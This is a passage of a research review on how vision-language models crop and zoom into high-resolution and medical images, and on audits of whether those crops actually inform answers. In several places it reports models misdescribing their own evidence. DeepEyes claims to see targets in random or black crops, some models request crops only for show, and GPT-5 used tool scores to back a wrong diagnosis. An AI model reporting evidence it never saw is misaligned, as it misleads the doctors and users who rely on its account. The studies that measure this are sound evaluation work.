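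The penalty per crop is an obvious possible cause, but GSPO's training data also contained no unanswerable questions. The model was therefore never rewarded for declining to answer, and may have become less likely to do so. Distinguishing the two causes would take separate experiments, and Wei and colleagues don't claim to have done this.

DPO's effect on Aperture-580 is uncertain. The published overall score fell by 4.8 points, but the scores for each question type rose or held steady. Averaging those scores, weighted by the number of questions of each type, gives a gain of about 1.5 points. GSPO's score fell by 6.7 points in the published total and by about 3 in the weighted average.

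Aperture-580 is also a narrow test. All its questions are in Chinese and are about everyday scenes, with no documents or charts. Its makers also trained the model it evaluates. The drop from 59 to 44 declined questions is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from a single training run.

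## Cropping in medical images

The first pass over an everyday photograph usually shows at least a smudge where the target is, but on a pathology slide it may show no trace of it. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and a scanner can record a slice at 40-fold magnification, where each pixel covers a quarter of a micrometre. The resulting whole-slide image can exceed 100,000 pixels on each side, or ten billion in total, more than 800 times as many as in the station photograph.

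If software shrinks such a slide to 1,024 pixels a side, a cell ten micrometres across goes from 40 pixels wide at full detail to less than half a pixel. A clump of cancer cells a quarter of a millimetre wide shrinks from 1,000 pixels to about 10, a third of the width of a token. The planner can still distinguish tissue from empty glass, but it has to choose its crops from an image in which individual cells aren't visible.

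### GIANT: a general model on a pathology slide

*Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (Buckley, Weihrauch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a general model can navigate a slide with no extra training. In the main tests of the method, called GIANT, GPT-5 both plans the navigation and reads the images.

1. A program shrinks the slide to about 1,000 pixels on its longer side and draws four evenly spaced guides along each axis, to help the model judge coordinates.
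2. The model reads the question, writes its reasoning and outputs a box of any size.
3. The program cuts the box from the full slide and renders it at about 1,000 pixels on its longer side. A large box gives a view of the tissue's structure, and a small one shows individual cells.
4. The crop and the reasoning stay in the model's context, and the model chooses another box. After at most 19 crops it has to answer.

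The researchers built a five-part test set of 934 questions on 868 slides. Three parts ask for a classification, one by cancer type, one by organ and one by prostate cancer grade. The fourth uses questions that a language model wrote from pathology reports. For the fifth, two pathologists wrote 128 questions that require searching the tissue, such as which region contains necrosis (dead tissue).

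To test whether the choice of region mattered, Buckley and colleagues also ran GPT-5 in the same loop with a program that returned random regions instead of the ones the model selected. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with every class weighted equally in the three classification tasks.

| Task | Overview only | Random crops | GIANT | Best specialised chat model | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
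| Cancer type, 30 options | 9.2 | 26.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 88.8 |
| Organ, 20 options | 36.2 | 49.4 | 54.1 | 50.6 | 93.4 |
| Prostate cancer grade, 6 options | 12.4 | 19.5 | 23.4 | 19.6 | 27.0 |
| Questions from reports | 54.0 | 52.5 | 58.0 | 70.5 | 39.0 |
| Pathologists' questions | 50.0 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 48.4 | 43.8 |

In four of the five tasks, GIANT beat every chat model trained on pathology images. SlideChat won the fifth, a set of report questions, but it had been trained on questions from the same pipeline that produced the test. GPT-5 also scored 54.0% on that set without any images, so the set is a poor test of vision.

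TITAN is a specialist model that condenses a whole slide into a list of numbers for classification and can't hold a conversation. It named the type of cancer correctly 88.8% of the time, against 32.3% for GIANT. It also identified organs more accurately, though its training had included images from the collection used for that test. A classifier like TITAN is the better choice for a laboratory that needs to sort slides into a fixed list of cancers, while GIANT makes more sense for questions that nobody has trained a classifier to answer.

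Most of GIANT's gain came from seeing any tissue up close, although Buckley and colleagues attribute it to deliberate cropping. In four of the five tasks, random crops provided about two thirds to three quarters of the improvement over the overview. Choosing the crops added 2 to 6 points, and each score has a sampling error of 2 to 4.5 points, but the chosen crops scored higher than the random ones in all five tasks. A pathologist who compared the two kinds of crops without knowing which was which preferred GIANT's in 24 cases and the random ones in 7, and found them equally helpful in 19. Random crops probably do this well because many of these slides are mostly tumour, so almost any close-up shows some.

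Another pathologist's review covered 28 of GIANT's attempts at open-ended diagnosis. The model tended to settle on a diagnosis early and reinterpret contrary evidence to fit it. It also described skin structures that weren't there and mistook the ordinary edge of a tissue sample for a surgical margin, which is checked for remaining tumor.

Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to CONCH, a pathology model that scores how well a crop matches a written description. GPT-5's accuracy on organs rose by 9.6 points, but its accuracy on cancer types fell by 13.7. In some attempts, GPT-5 proposed a wrong diagnosis and then used CONCH's scores to support it.

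### When to stop looking

GIANT's limit of 20 steps applies whether or not the model has found anything. *PathReasoning* (Zhang, Xu and Wang, 2025) lets the model decide when it has seen enough, up to a limit of ten rounds. In each of the first three rounds, GPT-4o picks one of 20 random points on the tissue. From the fourth round on, it can name any point. The program returns a close-up, and the model either continues or writes a stop signal.

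In 10 of 13 groups of cancers, PathReasoning identified the subtype more accurately than GPT-4o did from a single region chosen on the overview or from a vote over random regions. Accuracy rose with the number of rounds and began to level off at about ten. For this task, the system classifies the slide from its last crop alone, so stopping too early leaves it relying on the wrong evidence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss unusual areas and disease scattered over several places.

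Stopping early suits questions about subtype, because one good view of the tumour may be enough. Screening is harder because, as Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *JevNavAgent*, a single crop can prove that a slide contains cancer, but no single crop can rule it out. Their system uses a 2-billion-parameter model that, at each step, outputs probabilities for whether to stop, which of up to 32 candidate views to open next, and what the answer is. The model writes no text, so an episode takes about 6 seconds, compared with 67 to 70 for agents built on GPT-6.1.

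Teaching the model when to stop searching was difficult. In the first training examples, searches that ended in cancer were shorter than searches of healthy slides, so the model learned to treat a short search as a sign of cancer. It cleared only 7 of 23 healthy slides in a development set. Wu and colleagues then required every healthy example to include at least six views and two well-separated regions, and balanced the longer searches so that length no longer predicted the answer. They also trained the model's answer only at stopping points. After these changes, it cleared 22 of the 23.

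The main test used 129 slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, 49 of which contained metastases (cancer that had spread from the breast). Each system could open at most 12 views. It got credit for locating a metastasis only if it stopped on one at high magnification and called the slide positive.

| System | Average views on healthy slides | Cancer reported, of 49 | Cancer located, of 49 | Healthy slides cleared, of 80 | Correct, of 129 |
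|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 3.8 | 36 | 9 | 22 | 58 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6 | 25 | 5 | 39 | 64 |
| Random views | 12 | 2 | 0 | 76 | 78 |
| JevNavAgent | 11.8 | 15 | 11 | 75 | 90 |
| Always "no cancer" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The GPT agents typically chose one area, opened three or four views and answered. They reported cancer on about half or more of the healthy slides. JevNavAgent raised far fewer false alarms, but it missed 34 of the 49 slides with cancer and got only ten more slides right than a program that always answers "no cancer". Random views did well in GIANT's tests but located nothing here, because the target fills a tiny part of the slide.

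JevNavAgent located 11 metastases, all in the 22 slides with larger ones, and none of the 27 micrometastases, which are less than 2 millimetres across. Its search starts from an overview that barely shows micrometastases, and 12 views are too few to make up for that. At tenfold magnification, 12 views cover about half a percent of a slide 100,000 pixels square, although much of a slide is empty glass. When JevNavAgent classifies a slide as healthy, it has usually just run out of views without finding convincing evidence.

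Before its final reinforcement learning, JevNavAgent located only 4% of the metastases with a limit of 4 views and 10% with a limit of 12, while the share of healthy slides it cleared fell from 97.5% to 88.8%. This earlier version opened views of 11 tumours but stopped on only 5 of them. After reinforcement learning that rewarded stopping inside a tumour, and with the same stopping rule, the agent stopped on 8 of the 12 tumours it viewed.

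The older approach cuts the slide into tens of thousands of patches and processes every one in advance. Wu and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and ignores the question. But it skips no tissue, which is a great advantage when the task is to rule out cancer.

### Crops placed by a rule

In radiology, the anatomy is predictable enough for a program to place the crop without any model. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NV-Reason-CT*, do this for CT scans, which are three-dimensional images built from X-ray slices. Their model takes in a cube 384 millimetres on each side. The program resamples the scan so that each point stands for 2 millimetres, then places the cube by finding the lungs:

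1. It separates the body from air by density, and looks for large pockets of air enclosed by the body.
2. It accepts the likeliest pockets, judged by size and position, as lungs if they hold at least 250 millilitres together.
3. For a chest question, it centres the cube vertically on the lungs. For an abdominal question, it measures mostly downwards from the base of the lungs.
4. If it can't find the lungs, it places the cube against the edge of the scan.

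The rule is quick and gives the same result every time. A segmentation model or trained detector could also find the region, but Myronenko and colleagues wanted to avoid running and validating another model. They warn that the rule can misplace the cube when the lungs are absent from the scan or hard to identify.

Disease can itself make the crop miss the evidence. Fluid in the chest is far denser than air, so a pool of it at the bottom of the lungs would make their base seem higher than it is, and the abdominal cube would move up too. A tumour low in the pelvis could then fall outside the cube, even when the rule works as intended. Unlike a planner, the model can't request another box. A radiologist who relies on it should therefore check where the cube was before trusting a report of no abnormality.

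To reduce the risk that the model would treat a missing region as healthy, Myronenko and colleagues taught it that a finding was absent only if the scan fully covered the relevant part of the body. If coverage was partial or unknown, they left findings that the report didn't mention out of the training data.

The cube also doesn't enlarge anything, so the rule solves the problem of choosing a region but doesn't make small things in it easier to see. Each of the cube's 13,824 visual tokens covers a block 16 millimetres on each side, and a nodule 4 millimetres wide would fill less than a sixty-fourth of one block.

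### Segmentation as a closer look

Another way to direct a model's attention is to have a segmentation tool outline a tumour or organ exactly, as PixelEyes does for everyday objects. *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model does with a correct outline. The team collected 2,494 questions on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, endoscopy (camera images from inside the body) and CT. Each came with a reference outline of the relevant region, so a bad outline couldn't explain a wrong answer.

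On the chest X-rays, showing a fine-tuned 9B model the correct reference outline fixed a wrong answer on 8.1% of the questions but made a right answer wrong on 5.7%, which cancelled out most of the benefit.

How the program displayed the region also had a large effect on scores. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 the same outline of each region in 12 ways. A crop of the region scored 9.7 points higher than a coloured overlay on the chest X-rays, but 7.5 points lower on polyps (growths on the lining of the bowel), 6.0 lower on kidney CT scans and 4.7 lower on breast ultrasound. Measuring lines, like those a radiologist draws across a lump, raised the score by 14.7 points on the X-rays and lowered it by 6.0 on polyps.

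Huang and colleagues don't test why crops help in one case and hurt in another. The outline on the X-rays enclosed the whole lungs, so a crop removed little that was needed to answer the question. A crop of a polyp removes the surrounding bowel wall, which the model may use for comparison. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that a close-up is the best way to show a finding, even when its location is certain.

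Their system, TUNE, lets the model choose how to display the region and keeps the answer the model gave before seeing the outline. If its later answer differs, the model compares the two and selects one. On the same fine-tuned model, this raised average accuracy over seven question sets from 77.2% to 83.4%. The comparison step needed its own training, on cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. When Huang and colleagues only prompted the model to compare its answers, accuracy fell on all four sets where they tried it.

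### Erasing the lesion

A correct answer on an unaltered scan doesn't show that the model used the lesion, because it may have guessed from the wording of the question or the surrounding tissue. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested this by removing the lesion and asking again. Their main test has 507 cases from public collections of colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT, and experts had marked a lesion in 219 of them.

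Each of the 219 images has two edited versions. In the erased image, an inpainting program replaces the lesion with a fill that matches its surroundings. In the control image, the same program fills a region of the same shape elsewhere and leaves the lesion intact. Without the control, a model could do well by answering "absent" whenever an image looks edited.

Nine commercial models answered the same yes-or-no question about each version, such as whether the image shows a polyp. They could make up to three tool calls to enlarge a region or adjust the contrast. They could also refer the case to a person or ask for a better image.

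Gurram and colleagues' main measure, the evidence sensitivity gap, is the share of erased images on which the model answered "absent" or referred the case, minus the same share for the control images. A model scores 0 if it always gives the same answer or responds only to signs of editing. A perfect model scores 1.

| Model | Lesion images answered correctly (%) | Erased lesions still reported (%) | Lesions reported on unedited lesion-free images (%) | Evidence sensitivity gap |
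|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4 | 41.1 | 9.0 | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0 | 48.4 | 16.7 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 51.6 | 26.7 | 0.384 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6 | 52.1 | 23.3 | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3 | 53.9 | 23.6 | 0.329 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8 | 58.9 | 30.9 | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6 | 58.9 | 27.8 | 0.306 |
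| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8 | 61.6 | 27.8 | 0.269 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 0.758 |

All nine commercial models still reported the finding on at least 41% of the images from which it had been removed. Their accuracy on images with a lesion varied by only six points, so it didn't reveal this problem. None of the nine reported a finding when the image was plain grey, so something in the rest of the picture prompted the answer, not the wording of the question.

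Some questions were vague, and a "yes" to those could be right if the image showed another abnormality. But when the question named the finding, the models still reported it on 38% to 54% of the erased images. Gurram and colleagues also tried a cautionary prompt, solved examples, more reasoning, higher resolution and no tools. On a sample of 150 cases, three of the models reported 37% to 66% of erased lesions under each of these conditions.

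The most serious objection is that the erasure may have left signs of the finding in the image. For example, a brain tumour displaces the tissue around it, and filling in the tumour doesn't move that tissue back. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images were edited, read 36 of the erased images and reported the finding on 16. The study's own criterion allowed far fewer, so the percentages in the table include answers that may have been right.

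On the 20 images that the specialists accepted as free of the finding, the nine models still reported it 43.3% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 32% to 56%. That is the best evidence that the effect is real, but only one specialist reviewed each type of image, and one of the two specialists is an author of the study. More radiologists are still reading the images.

MedScope-4B, the last model in the table, is a small open model that Gurram and colleagues trained on images edited in this way. On the 20 accepted images, it reported the finding once. But the training did not make it better at reading medical images in general. On a new set from other sources, it was right on only 47.6% of the images with a lesion, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon, and it missed a collapsed lung on all 48 X-rays that showed one. On 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one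 without, it did no better than the model it was built from. A later version, trained on both edited and unedited images, improved on such pairs.

### What a visible crop proves

The erasure study shows that a zoom tool by itself doesn't prevent a model from reporting a lesion that has been erased. A model that enlarged the erased spot would have seen only filled-in tissue. If it still reported a lesion that the specialists could not see, it had not enlarged the right spot, had misread the close-up, or had based its answer on something else. The study doesn't measure how crops affect answers, because zooming was optional and the effect also appeared without tools.

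A doctor can't tell from the model's trajectory on an ordinary scan whether the model read the lesion or guessed from the surrounding tissue, because both can lead to the same crop and the same answer. A crop that contains the lesion shows that the evidence was available to the model and lets the doctor check the finding, but it doesn't show that the answer came from that evidence. The doctor learns more when the crop misses the lesion, because that is a good reason to doubt whatever the model wrote next.

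### Question sets and clinical benefit

Nearly all of these results come from question sets, which differ from medical practice in, among other things, how common disease is. In the erasure study, 43% of the cases had a lesion. Suppose a clinic used Gemini 4 Argon, the best of the nine commercial models, on 1,000 images of which 50 showed a lesion. At the rates in the table, it would find about 44 of the 50 and raise about 86 false alarms, so about two thirds of its positive results would be wrong. The true share might be lower, because some of the supposedly lesion-free images may contain real findings.

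Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions also tell the model what to look for. The pathologist in the GIANT study reviewed open-ended diagnoses because making them is harder than choosing from a list, and found the errors described above. Only 36 cases in the erasure study used an open-ended request.

Some of the studies come closer to clinical use. PathReasoning sorted patients into risk groups whose later survival differed significantly, but it used archived slides from patients whose outcomes were already known. In NV-Reason-CT, radiologists who reviewed scans with the model's help rated their confidence favourably, and the average reported time to interpret a scan and write it up fell by half. Faster reporting benefits patients only if radiologists miss no more than before. Myronenko and colleagues call this study preliminary.

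Gurram and colleagues did not test any model prospectively (on new patients as they arrive), and none of the results here shows that a cropping model reduced missed cancers or unnecessary biopsies. To show this, a trial would have to compare doctors working with and without the model and track their patients' outcomes.

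## Testing whether the answer depends on the crop

The erasure study changed the picture, but other researchers change only what the crop tool returns. If the model gives the same answer after an irrelevant crop, it probably didn't need the real crop.

Requesting a crop can also influence a model's answer regardless of what the crop contains, perhaps by making the model more confident in the answer it already favored. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from the effect of the crop's contents in an audit of six open models on V*, both versions of HR-Bench, VisualProbe and MME-RealWorld-Lite.

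### With the tool, without it, and with random crops

Wang and colleagues first ran each model with its crop tool and again with instructions that mention no tool. They then restored the tool, but whenever the model requested a crop, the program returned one of the same shape from a random place in the picture. The model could react to the wrong crop and ask again, up to 12 times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on V*.

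| Model | Direct answering | Own crops | Random crops | Random crops, answer forced at the limit | Attempts that hit the limit with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | – | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | – | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | – | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 | 59.2% |
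| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 84.8% |

DeepEyes scored about the same in all three conditions, so neither the tool nor the contents of its crops made a measurable difference. Mini-o3 gained 5.5 points from its own crops and lost 64 points when the crops were random.

That loss is partly an artefact of the call limit. In a question about what a glove was made of, Mini-o3 received an irrelevant crop, wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove, and requested another region. This was a sensible reaction, but every further crop was random too. Its average number of requests rose from 2.1 to 9.1 per question, and an attempt that used up its requests without answering counted as wrong.

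Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test and made each model answer once it reached the limit. Qwen3-VL-8B recovered most of its loss. After a series of bad crops, Mini-o3 scored only 36.6%, less than half of its score with no crops.

How much a model depends on crops is therefore different from how much it benefits from them. Even when forced to answer, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 18 points with random crops, while its own crops had improved its score by 7 points over direct answering.

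Qwen3-VL-8B's score also depended on the kind of false crop. It scored 61.8% when the program returned plain black images, twice its score with random crops. In one example with a black image, it apologised for a technical problem and answered from the original picture. A random crop from the same photograph is harder to recognise as a fault.

The comparison with direct answering can overstate the effect of cropping. Thyme scored 3 points higher with the tool, but it averaged only 0.1 crops per question, so most of that difference probably comes from the change of instructions or from chance.

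The tool's effect also varied by benchmark. It raised Mini-o3's score by 21.3 points on VisualProbe, whose questions resemble the ones that model was trained on, and lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 3.7 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite. It did not improve DeepEyes's score on any of the five benchmarks.

### What a steady score means

DeepEyes's steady score could be a good sign, because a model that detects a wrong crop, ignores it and answers from its first view would also score about 83%.

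One way to check is to give the model a perfect crop. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* replaced the crops of two models, DeepEyes and CoF-sft (a cropping model trained on worked examples), with either random noise or the correct region. It also varied how many tokens the first pass could use. The scores are percentages on V*.

| Model | First-pass limit (tokens) | Own crop | Noise | Oracle crop |
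|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 16,384 | 85.9 | 85.4 | 87.5 |
| DeepEyes | 1,024 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 77.5 |
| CoF-sft | 16,384 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| CoF-sft | 1,024 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 83.8 |

With the larger limit, the first pass already contains nearly all the detail, so it isn't surprising that noise did little harm. With the smaller limit, DeepEyes lost ten points because its first view was coarser, and giving it a sharp crop of exactly the right region recovered fewer than two of them. CoF-sft regained eleven points when given such crops, so it could read a good crop but often failed to request one.

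Another check is to read what the model writes about the crop. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the first crop in each V* attempt with either a crop centred on the target or a random crop that missed it. A judge model then decided whether the next piece of reasoning described the target as visible.

| Model | Target in the crop, model denies it | Target not in the crop, model reports it |
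|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% |

DeepEyes's output described the target as visible in almost every random crop and in 98% of entirely black crops. Its reasoning treated bad crops as good ones, so the model was evidently not discounting them.

CodeV made the opposite mistake. Its developers rewarded it for zooming in on the right region, but it usually answered that the target was not there. It still got about 81% of V* questions right, so a model can score well while making either mistake.

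When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, the model falsely reported seeing the target in 52% of random crops at the start and in all of them by the end. Over the same period, its accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. They suspect that false reports increased because the model could answer many of the training questions from its first view.

FaithTwI, the last model in the table, is their attempt to fix this. It trains only on questions where the correct crop currently improves its answers, and it earns a small bonus for answering without the tool when it can. On the 8K version of HR-Bench, it scored 77.3% with the tool and 71.5% without it, so its crops do help.

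However, the experiments only partly support the explanation. Without the question selection and the bonus, the model still judged 91.9% of crops correctly, compared with 94.5% for the full method. Without the 1,000 worked examples that came before reinforcement learning, it judged only 51.9% correctly. In some of those examples, the first crop misses the evidence and the response points this out. Teaching the model to describe crops accurately seems to have mattered more for this skill than choosing the right questions.

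### Measuring what one crop contributes

Replacing every crop changes the whole course of an attempt, including how many more crops the model requests. Wang and colleagues' most precise test, which uses multiple-choice questions, replaces only one crop at a fixed point.

1. Pause the attempt just before the crop and make the model choose an answer at once. Record the probability it gives to each option.
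2. Subtract the probability of the most likely wrong option from that of the correct one. Call this gap *g*. It runs from −1 (certain of a wrong answer) to +1 (certain of the right one).
3. Return the crop the model requested and measure *g* again.
4. Go back to the same point, return a random crop of the same shape in answer to the same request, and measure *g* again. Average the result over three random crops.

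The Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the change that the real crop produces minus the change that the random crop produces:

VEG = (*g*<sub>real</sub> − *g*<sub>before</sub>) − (*g*<sub>random</sub> − *g*<sub>before</sub>) = *g*<sub>real</sub> − *g*<sub>random</sub>

Suppose the station question has four options. Before the crop, the model gives "14" a probability of 0.40 and "11" a probability of 0.35, so *g* is 0.05. After the real crop, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, so *g* is 0.85. After a random crop, they are 0.50 and 0.30, so *g* is 0.20. Requesting a crop, whatever it showed, added 0.15 to *g*. The real crop added another 0.65, which is the VEG.

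The subtraction removes the effect of requesting the crop, since the model has written the same text in both cases. The table gives averages over all the crops each model requested on V*.

| Model | Change in *g* after the real crop | Change in *g* after a random crop | VEG | Crops with VEG near zero | Crops requested when *g* was already above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% | 37% |
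| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% | 64% |

DeepEyes's preference for the right answer rose sharply after each crop, but almost as much after a random, irrelevant crop. Without this control, DeepEyes would appear to benefit more from zooming than the other models. Perhaps it has learned to settle on an answer only after receiving a crop, whatever the crop shows.

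Random crops did not help Qwen3-VL-8B, so its gain from the real crops came from their content. Before 64% of its crop requests, the model already assigned the right answer a probability close to 1, so those crops could add little. On the remaining requests, the average VEG was 0.55.

Mini-o3's crops became less useful as a search went on. The average VEG was 0.104 for the first crop, 0.070 for the second, 0.032 for the third and 0.011 after that. Later crops come disproportionately from hard questions, so the decline doesn't prove that long searches are pointless.

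VEG measures what the model would answer if it had to stop at that point. Like Liu and colleagues' formula for choosing crops, it therefore undervalues a wide crop that only helps the model decide where to look next.

### Where the accuracy gain comes from

Wang and colleagues then used these measurements to sort every attempt into one of four groups.

- **No call:** the model never requested a crop.
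- **Calling without looking:** *g* was above 0.95 before the first crop, or no crop in the attempt had a VEG of at least 0.01.
- **Looking without planning:** at least one crop helped, but the model went on cropping after *g* had passed 0.95, or it used up its requests.
- **Calibrated:** at least one crop helped, and the model stopped in time.

Each group's contribution to the tool's overall gain is its share of attempts multiplied by its average gain over direct answering. For Qwen3-VL-8B on V*, the sum is as follows.

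| Group | Share of attempts | Gain over direct answering (points) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | 5.2% | −8.8 | −0.5 |
| Calling without looking | 70.7% | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Calibrated | 20.9% | +36.2 | +7.6 |
| Looking without planning | 3.1% | −2.1 | −0.1 |
| All attempts | 100% | | +6.9 |

The calibrated attempts, about a fifth of the total (roughly 40 of the 191 questions), contributed 0.209 × 36.2 = 7.6 points. This exceeds the overall gain of 6.9 points because the other groups together lost a little. The rounded figures add up to 6.8. On the 4K version of HR-Bench, a tenth of Qwen3-VL-8B's attempts contributed 4.4 points of its 5.0-point gain.

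The result doesn't depend much on the exact thresholds. When Wang and colleagues varied the 0.95 cut-off between 0.80 and 0.99, the calibrated share stayed between 18% and 25% and its contribution between 7.4 and 7.8 points.

But the gains are concentrated in the calibrated attempts partly because of the definitions. Both *g* and VEG use the correct answer, and an attempt counts as calibrated only if a crop moved the model towards that answer, so gains should be expected there. The size of the group is more informative, since only about one attempt in five needed a crop, got a useful one and ended properly.

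"Calling without looking" is also a harsh label for much of its group, because a model that is already nearly certain of the right answer can read its crop correctly and still score a VEG of zero. Such a crop wastes tokens, but the score doesn't show that the model ignored it. There is some separate evidence that models request crops for show, since the model had written its final answer before the first crop in about 58% of this group's attempts, compared with about 28% of the calibrated ones.

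The other models' attempts divide differently. Mini-o3 had the largest calibrated group, at 45.0% of attempts, which supplied 3.3 of its 5.5 points. For DeepEyes, 7.9% of attempts were calibrated and 72.8% were calling without looking. The remaining 19.4% count as having no call, but the audit also reports that the model made 1.0 crops per question on average, so some attempts that did include a crop are probably in the wrong group.

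### Closed models

The audit covers only open models because VEG requires the model's probabilities, and Wang and colleagues could not replace the images that OpenAI's o3 creates for itself. They tested no tools other than cropping. They suspect that the wasted crops result from training that rewards only the final answer, but confirming this would require comparing training runs that differ only in the reward.

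*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test closed models. The model writes down the visual operation it wants, such as cropping, highlighting an object or drawing a line, and the researchers' program carries it out and sends back the image, so the researchers can send back a wrong image instead. Their 1,200 problems range from geometry diagrams to robot scenes, and they removed any problem that a model could usually solve from a written caption. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

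| Model | Reasoning in text only | Operation described but not carried out | Operation carried out | Wrong image returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Only o3 did better with the images than with text alone, and only by 0.3 points. But wrong images lowered every model's score, so the models were using the images they got back. The average loss was 13.6 points on problems about 3D scenes. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same strong dependence and small benefit on V*.

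The returned images were often faulty even when the program was meant to follow the request. A judge model scored how well the images matched the request, and the four models averaged between 0.59 and 0.63 out of 1. An ordinary crop can't go wrong this way, so these results probably understate what cropping alone does for closed models. Yan and colleagues also report that wrong images changed the answer on 33% to 54% of problems, but some of those answers would have changed on a second run anyway.

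### Comparing the answer with the region

Replacing crops requires control of the cropping tool, but a simpler check needs only the saved trajectories and images with the evidence marked. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViEBench, a benchmark for this check with 200 multiple-choice questions on high-resolution images. The evidence fills less than 1% of the image area on average. Half the questions ask what something looks like, and half also require background knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Each question falls into one of four categories, according to whether the answer was right and whether a crop included the evidence.

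| Model and question type | Right, evidence found | Right, evidence not found | Wrong, evidence found | Wrong, evidence not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, perception | 41% | 38% | 3% | 18% |
| DeepEyes, reasoning | 27% | 33% | 13% | 27% |
| Mini-o3, perception | 65% | 8% | 10% | 17% |
| Mini-o3, reasoning | 47% | 11% | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, perception | 71% | 9% | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning | 56% | 17% | 13% | 15% |

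DeepEyes got nearly half of its correct answers on perception questions without cropping the evidence, which is consistent with the random-crop results. Mini-o3 found the evidence 78% of the time on both types of question, by the benchmark's own count, but its accuracy fell from 73% on perception questions to 58% on questions that required reasoning about the evidence.

The rule for deciding whether a crop found the evidence is lenient. A crop passes if it contains more than half of the marked region, or if more than half of the crop lies inside that region, so a crop of the entire photograph passes. Thyme zoomed on only 16% of perception questions but is credited with finding the evidence on 38%, so the count must include something besides zooms, perhaps code that loads the whole picture.

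As with the medical images, even a well-placed crop and a right answer don't prove that the model used the evidence, so the check is most useful for finding suspicious right answers.

### Looking for errors in the written reasoning

One might hope to find unused crops by reading the reasoning. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *What, Whether and How?*, examined 7,558 trajectories from DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and two versions of a third cropping model, ViGoRL. They found seven kinds of error:

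- The model misses an object.
- It gets an attribute such as colour or material wrong.
- It misjudges a relationship, such as which object is on the left.
- It misunderstands the question.
- It uses the tool wrongly.
- Its answer is right but doesn't follow from the reasoning before it.
- It settles the answer early, so the later steps are redundant.

The last two are what we would expect to see if the model did not use the crop, and a benchmark that checks only the answer would count both as successes.

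Five annotators then labelled each step in a selection of 1,206 trajectories and judged 41% of the 12,714 steps wrong. That isn't the error rate of cropping models in general, because Zhou and colleagues kept only one trajectory per question and discarded low-quality ones.

The labels were used to test whether other vision-language models can do this checking automatically. People judged about 81% of the steps correctly. The highest-scoring model, the small open LLaVA-OneVision-7B, got 52.4%, but this doesn't show that it can check steps. Since 52.8% of the steps are correct, approving every step would score about the same, and the model caught under 4% of each type of error. Gemini-2.5-Flash caught 38% of the mistakes in using tools, and GPT-4o caught 5%.

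These checkers date from 2024 and 2025, and current models would presumably do better. But a fluent false report, such as DeepEyes's descriptions of black images, is hard to catch from the text alone, so the checker has to compare every claim with the crop.

### Tasks that need more than a crop

V* and similar tests measure whether a model can find one small thing in an image. *Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisualToolBench, which tests whether a model can combine image operations with other work. Its 1,204 open-ended tasks come from medicine, finance, sport, science and everyday life, and about half are conversations with several turns. The model has six tools, including web search, a calculator and one that runs Python code on the images.

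Human contributors wrote the tasks and a list of requirements for each. A response passes only if it meets every requirement marked as critical, so scores are low, but they have risen quickly. In October 2025 the best model, GPT-5 with extended reasoning, passed 18.68% of tasks. A later version of *Beyond Seeing* reports 27.39% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Muse Spark 1.1 leads the leaderboard at 44.77%.

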